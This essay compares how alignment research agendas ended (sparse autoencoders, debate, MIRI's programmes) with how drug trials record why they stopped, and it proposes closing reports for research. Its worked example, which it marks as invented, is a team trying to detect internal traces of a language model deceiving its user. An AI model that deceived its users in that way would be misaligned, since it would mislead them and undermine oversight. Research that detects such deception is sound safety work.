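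Papert's description matches the theorems more closely, even though it suited him by then. He also wrote, against his own interest, that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had pursued it partly because they believed misleading applications of neural networks were wasting money and effort.

The people who revived neural networks also had reasons to tell the history in their own favor. Papert joked that the standard history had become a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. That story makes the revival look good and leaves out how badly the researchers of the 1960s were stuck.

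An explanation deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Widrow gained nothing by saying that his group had failed. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) is more credible because it admits that mistakes by the team or flaws in the theory, and not only slow progress, might have ended the 2017 programme.

MIRI (2024) is harder to assess because it is a farewell to the agent foundations team, and an employer is unlikely to list its colleagues' mistakes in a farewell. The record supports the deadline as a reason, since MIRI had told readers in April that it was losing hope of a solution in time and becoming relatively more hopeful about an international halt to frontier AI. But the move towards policy also gave MIRI reasons to end the team's work that were unrelated to the quality of the mathematics.

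### The tests applied to alignment agendas

The table gives the answers for sparse autoencoders, debate and MIRI's two programmes. "Unknown" means that the public record doesn't settle the point.

| Question | Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind | Debate | MIRI's agent foundations | MIRI's 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed? | Classifiers built on a few features did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts | The 2020 rules could not handle obfuscated arguments | Löb's theorem ruled out one simple solution to the trust problem; nothing refuted the general theory | Unknown, because MIRI published very little |
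| What came before the exit? | Negative results, and a judgement that other work was more useful | The field has made no full exit; researchers changed the rules after failures | Shorter timelines and a move to policy | Slow progress under a deadline; the detailed results are unknown |
| Would more time or money restart it? | Perhaps, if someone made progress on the main flaws | It is still under way | Yes for several researchers; probably not for MIRI's leaders | Some staff attempted a rescue; whether more resources would have helped is unknown |
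| Do those who left still use the core claims? | Partly; Nanda still favours the tool for finding unknown concepts | Irving, one of the inventors, went on to develop new versions | Yes; Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat have resumed the work | Many at MIRI had some hope in 2020; their present views are unknown |
| Do outsiders agree? | Mostly about known concepts; Marks disputes what the test measured | Unknown; the main accounts come from people working on debate | No; some doubt that it is relevant, while others blame MIRI's methods | Unknown; outsiders can't examine the work |
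| Did work resume and succeed? | Work on features continues with other tools; their eventual success is unknown | Yes, with a theorem for stable arguments; its practical value is unknown | Yes in 2026; success is unknown | No public revival; whether one would succeed is unknown |

Of these cases, Google DeepMind's exit from sparse autoencoders comes closest to an ending based on evidence, but the evidence was against a particular promise about how useful they would be. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out uses in other tasks. Saying that researchers refuted sparse autoencoders repeats part of the mistake people made about *Perceptrons*, because the conclusion goes further than the failed test supports.

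Debate remains neither refuted nor vindicated, because its rules were repaired but many real arguments may fall outside the theorem.

The answers suggest that agent foundations ended mostly for practical reasons, though there is still serious doubt about whether the theory will ever apply to real systems. One commenter on the 2024 announcement at first thought dropping the team was a bad move and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the researchers, the commenter decided the team would be better off at an organisation that believed in its work. Outsiders could therefore support the separation without sharing MIRI's pessimism.

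Nobody outside MIRI can classify the 2017 programme without seeing the unpublished research, and even the timing is hard to interpret. In 2020 many of the researchers moved to quieter, more rural places because of the pandemic. MIRI found that this shortened feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 programme. The exit followed disappointing results, worry about a deadline and a new way of working, and outsiders can't tell from the public record how much each mattered.

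The return of agent foundations at Resolution is about as informative as the return of neural networks in the 1980s. It shows that capable people never thought the agenda was refuted, and that a funder will now pay them to continue. Gillen offers a standard for judging their future work. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they haven't yet seen and use that reasoning to make design decisions. Gillen wants a theory that would let them do the same for a superintelligent system that has learned a great deal, changed itself and dealt with other agents. If the team uses such reasoning to make a correct prediction about a real AI system, it will have evidence that the agenda was sound.

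## What is gained by recording why work stopped

To learn why an alignment agenda ended, people usually have to piece together forum posts and recollections. Researchers who stop a drug trial early generally have to give a reason in a public register. They have written tens of thousands of these entries, so others can check how useful such records are.

### How a drug trial ends on the record

In the United States, companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a new drug. The FDA's *Step 3* describes the phases of testing in people. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose and side effects in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials, with up to several hundred patients, collect more safety data and help researchers plan the next phase. Phase 3 trials last one to four years, involve 300 to 3,000 patients, and test whether the drug helps. Phase 4 trials come after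 approval. About 70% of drugs go on from phase 1 to phase 2, and about a third of those go on to phase 3.

Researchers register their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website. Under its *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*, a suspended trial may resume, a terminated trial will not, and a withdrawn trial stopped before anyone enrolled. In all three cases, researchers must give the reason in a 250-character field named "Why Study Stopped". According to Florida State University's *Clinical Trial Registration Data Elements*, they must do this in the same update that changes the trial's status. A trial that runs to its planned end counts as completed, even if the drug did not work.

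### Failures that never reach a journal

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. By the end of 2015, the FDA had approved 230 of them, regulators elsewhere had approved another 66, and the remaining 344 (54%) had failed. The researchers worked out the main reason for each failure from company filings, press releases, investor calls and similar sources. They also searched for journal articles reporting the trial results.

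| Main reason for failure | Drugs | Share of failures | Drugs with published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of efficacy | 195 | 57% | 101 (52%) |
| Safety | 59 | 17% | 31 (53%) |
| Commercial or other strategic reasons | 74 | 22% | 6 (8%) |
| Unknown | 16 | 5% | 0 |

Journals give a distorted picture of why drugs fail. Of the 138 failed drugs with published results, 132 (96%) had failed on efficacy or safety, but those reasons account for only 74% of all failures. Drugs dropped for practical reasons rarely appear in journals, so a reader who doesn't know about them will naturally assume that a drug nobody mentions any more didn't work.

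Some non-publication is hard to avoid. A trial that stops because the money has run out may have too few patients to show anything, and a bankrupt company may have nobody left to write the paper. Commercial reasons accounted for 32% of failures at companies with annual revenue below $1 billion, compared with 12% at larger ones. But when results stay in a company's files, nobody outside it can learn from them. London and Kimmelman, in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*, argue that a well-designed trial is useful even when the drug fails, because it supplies evidence about theories of disease.

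### Comparing stated reasons with genetic evidence

The stated reason for stopping work might be an excuse. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, found a way to check this on a large scale. Most drugs act on a particular target, usually a protein made from one gene. If people with an unusual version of that gene are more or less likely to get a disease, that is some reason to think a drug acting on the target will affect the disease. Earlier studies had found that drugs with this kind of genetic support are more likely to progress through trials.

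The team trained a language model to sort the explanations for why trials stopped, using about 3,100 stopped trials that other researchers had sorted by hand and 447 more that had stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic. To test the model, team members labelled another 1,675 entries. The model scored between 0.70 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect, depending on whose labels were used, and the labellers often disagreed with each other too. The team then ran the model on all 28,561 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had stopped early by late November 2021.

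The most common reason for stopping was a shortage of participants, at 37%. Only 7.6% of the trials had stopped for a negative result, meaning that the drug seemed not to work or continuing looked futile, and about 3% had stopped over safety. Both shares are far below those of Hwang and colleagues, probably because the two studies count different things. Many drugs that don't work fail in trials that run to their planned end, which the register lists as completed.

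Razuvayevskaya and colleagues then compared how often stopped trials and other trials had genetic support. The odds of having support were 0.73 times as high for stopped trials as for the comparison trials, and 0.61 times as high for trials stopped for a negative result. If 20% of the comparison trials had support, about 15% of all stopped trials and 13% of the negative ones would have it. The team repeated the comparison using other scientists' experiments, which had disabled the gene in mice and looked for signs of the disease. By that measure, trials with negative results had the weakest support of any group.

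Trials that stopped because of the pandemic showed no association with genetic support, as one would expect of a purely practical reason, since the pandemic interrupted good and bad ideas alike. But trials that stopped for lack of participants, problems with the design or business reasons also had less support than usual. The team had not expected this for recruitment, and suspects that some researchers had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave. A weak idea might also help cause the shortage of participants, if doctors send fewer patients to trials of drugs they doubt.

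Under either explanation, an onlooker who hears that a trial ended for practical reasons should lower their estimate of the drug a little, as with the alignment team that welcomes a new forecast as a respectable reason to quit. The change should be small because genetic support is only a rough guide to whether a drug works, and about a third of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021 had no such support.

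### A drug that came back

Nirogacestat's history includes both failed tests and a loss of commercial interest. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *FDA Approves Nirogacestat, the First-Ever Targeted Therapy for Desmoid Tumors*, researchers first developed it for Alzheimer's disease, where it was not effective, and later tried it on several cancers with equally disappointing results. It had, however, done well against desmoid tumours, rare growths that can damage nearby tissue but don't spread to other organs. *A Phase I, dose-finding study in patients with advanced solid malignancies* reports that five of the seven desmoid patients whose response doctors could assess had a partial response.

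Pfizer was about to abandon nirogacestat when the leaders of the Desmoid Tumor Research Foundation (DTRF), a patient group, saw results suggesting that it might help. The Pharma Letter's *Trial hit paints mixed picture for gamma secretase blockers* (2022) lists the drug among the assets that Pfizer spun out because they fell outside its strategic focus. A new company, SpringWorks Therapeutics, licensed it. DTRF says that Pfizer staff supported the effort and that the foundation helped find patients for the phase 3 trial. The FDA (2023) approved nirogacestat based on that trial of 142 patients, making it the first approved treatment for desmoid tumours.

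Recording nirogacestat only as a failure would have been accurate for Alzheimer's but wrong for desmoid tumours. Seven patients are too few to prove much, but their results were enough to show outsiders that desmoid tumours were worth investigating. The example is also subject to selection bias, because people celebrate shelved drugs that later succeed and seldom hear about those that were revived and failed again.

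### What the register leaves out

An entry of 250 characters can be accurate and still reveal very little. BioSpace's *Pfizer's Pipeline Pruning Ends Early-Stage STING Trial* reports that Pfizer ended an early trial of another cancer drug for "strategic business reasons" and said the decision was not based on concerns about safety or efficacy. This is more useful than giving no reason, because it rules out those concerns, but a strategic reason could still be a budget cut, a rival's good results or a feeling that other drugs looked more exciting.

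*Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) reviews the entries for 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university medical centres. Researchers gave non-scientific reasons for stopping 66% of the trials, mostly trouble finding participants, and scientific reasons for stopping 22%. They gave no reason for 10%, and a reason too vague to classify, such as "Protocol modification", for 3%.

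Rivera, Bantayan and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials*, tried to check the stated reasons against enrolment figures. Of 2,202 trials that ended early, 1,571 had enrolled less than 80% of the participants they planned for, but only about half of those gave low recruitment as the reason. Among trials that ended because of a sponsor or business decision, 66% had fallen short. This doesn't show that the sponsors were covering up a recruitment problem, because almost any trial that stops early will have fewer participants than planned, whatever the real reason. Of the trials that stopped for futility, 62% had fallen short too.

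There is better evidence that companies are not fully truthful when they announce bad news. If the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie compared these letters with the companies' press releases. 21% of the press releases gave none of the reasons in the letter, and companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) notes that no company published the letter itself.

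Alignment researchers would find a short field even harder to fill in usefully. A late-stage drug trial has a named drug, a named disease and an outcome the researchers chose in advance. An alignment agenda may have no equivalent for any of them. The team with the deception detector had to decide what counts as deception before it could say whether anything had failed.

### A closing report for a research agenda

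Alignment teams could do better by writing a closing report when they stop work, using about two pages to cover what they tried, what failed and why the work ended. The table shows how the three deception researchers might have filled one in when their grant lapsed. All the details are invented.

| Entry | The deception team's report |
|---|---|
| Core claims | The same kind of trace appears in a language model's internal activity every time it deceives its user. An answer counts as deceptive only if the model answers the same question correctly when it has no reason to lie. |
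| Milestones expected and met | Month 12: find the trace in one small model (met in month 14). Month 24: find it in three more (found in one, missed in two). Month 36: look for it in models that the team has trained to deceive (not attempted). |
| What failed | The detector missed the trace in two small models. A labelling script had counted jokes as lies, so about 15% of the examples were wrong. The detector also worked only on short answers, and the team doesn't know why. |
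| Deciding reason | The grant ended in month 30 and the funder did not renew it. One researcher had already decided to leave after the missed milestone. |
| Probability that the core claim is sound | 40%, down from 50% at the start. The three researchers separately gave 55%, 40% and 25%. |
| What would justify resuming | Relabel the examples by hand and run the detector on the two small models again, which should take two weeks. If it finds the trace in both, run the main experiment. |

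The 40% comes from Bayes' rule. The team thinks that, with such poor labels, it had a 60% chance of finding no trace in either model if the claim is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. Finding no trace in either model therefore lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 40%.

The last entry is probably the most useful to a successor. Suppose the team expects that with clean labels the detector would find the trace in both models 60% of the time if the claim is true, and 5% of the time if it is false. Finding it in both would then raise the probability that the claim is true from 40% to 89%. If the chance of missing it in both is 20% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, two more misses would lower the probability to 13%. A student who reads the report learns that two weeks of work could greatly reduce the uncertainty about the claim.

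The report has separate entries for the deciding reason and the probability because a team that has lost its grant still has an opinion about its idea. It also leaves room for more than one reason. Nine of the trials that Yerunkar and colleagues studied had both a scientific and a non-scientific reason listed, and the researchers had to count all nine as scientific. If the deception team had to pick one reason, it would presumably pick the lost grant, and nobody would learn that a member had been discouraged by the results.

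### How near alignment has come

In 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to automate AI safety research, published a frank account of closing it. Its system was meant to take a researcher's description of an experiment, write the code, run it and return a report. Coordinal raised $125,000 in 2025, and the founder parted from two successive cofounders before making a final push early in 2026. During that push, Coordinal's average score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks for AI systems, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, at a cost of about $30,000 in computing. The founder also worked on an app, but a friend who tried it couldn't work out how to use it. By then the founder was burned out and had decided to stop unless someone funded the work. Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget in April, citing too little research experience.

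This account includes much of what a closing report should. It states the original bet, gives results, and lists several reasons for stopping, including the founder's own mistakes, such as not setting sharper milestones. It gives no probability that the bet was sound. The founder has kept the code and may return to it, but the account names no test that would justify doing so.

The founder also concluded that the big AI companies build such tools anyway, faster than an outside group can. That is a good reason not to run this company. But if other companies were building working versions, automating research was, if anything, more feasible than it had seemed. A reader who heard only that the bet failed could easily conclude that automating research was less feasible.

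Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders and Barnes and Christiano's account of debate both describe exactly what failed. MIRI's 2020 update is less useful to later researchers because the results behind it are unpublished.

The yearly shallow reviews of technical AI safety cover far more agendas, with a short entry on each. They are useful for finding out who is working on what, and a reader who compares one year with the next may notice that work on an agenda seems to have stopped. Though an outsider's short entry can't replace an account by the people who did the work, the reviewers could add a line for each stopped agenda that gives the deciding reason and points to a closing report, or write "unknown" if nobody has written one.

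### Getting teams to write them, and to write them honestly

No one pays researchers to write closing reports, and people who have just lost a grant have more urgent things to do. But a report that takes three researchers a week each uses only three person-weeks. A successor team of three that repeats their six wasted months loses 78, so the report is worth writing if it has more than about a 4% chance of sparing one team that loss. Since the benefit goes to strangers, the funder should probably pay for the report, perhaps by holding back the last 2% of a grant until it arrives.

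The trial registers suggest asking researchers for only a short explanation of why they stopped. In the German group that Yerunkar and colleagues studied, only 35% of terminated trials had results reported anywhere, compared with 78% of completed ones, but 86% of the terminated trials had a recorded reason for stopping. Apparently, people who won't write a paper will still write a sentence or two. High standards can also delay publication. MIRI staff long wanted to release a strategic document from 2017 but repeatedly failed to produce a revision that satisfied them. They eventually released the draft almost unedited, with reminders of its age.

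Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Some alignment work belongs to companies, and some might help people build dangerous systems. A team can usually still publish its dates, its deciding reason and its probability, and leave a full, sealed report with its funder or another body that both sides trust. Someone can then check the public version against the sealed report later. Without the letters the FDA had kept, Lurie's team could not have shown that press releases differed from the FDA's reasons. Until the report is unsealed, though, it does little for a successor, who would need the technical details to save the six months.

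Researchers may also not know why they failed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' finding about recruitment suggests that stated reasons are often incomplete, and some of the people who gave them may have been sincere. A closing report can allow for this by recording what happened separately from why. If the deception team can't choose between explanations, it can divide its confidence among them, say 60% that there is no such trace, 30% that the labels were to blame and 10% that the detector was faulty. The members should write down their figures before discussing them, because a spread from 25% to 55% is worth knowing about.

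Even careful authors tend to overrate their own ideas. A funder could measure this by choosing closing reports at random and paying for the cheap tests they propose. If the teams gave their claims a 40% chance on average, about 8 in 20 should hold up. If only 2 do, readers will know to discount the next set of reports.
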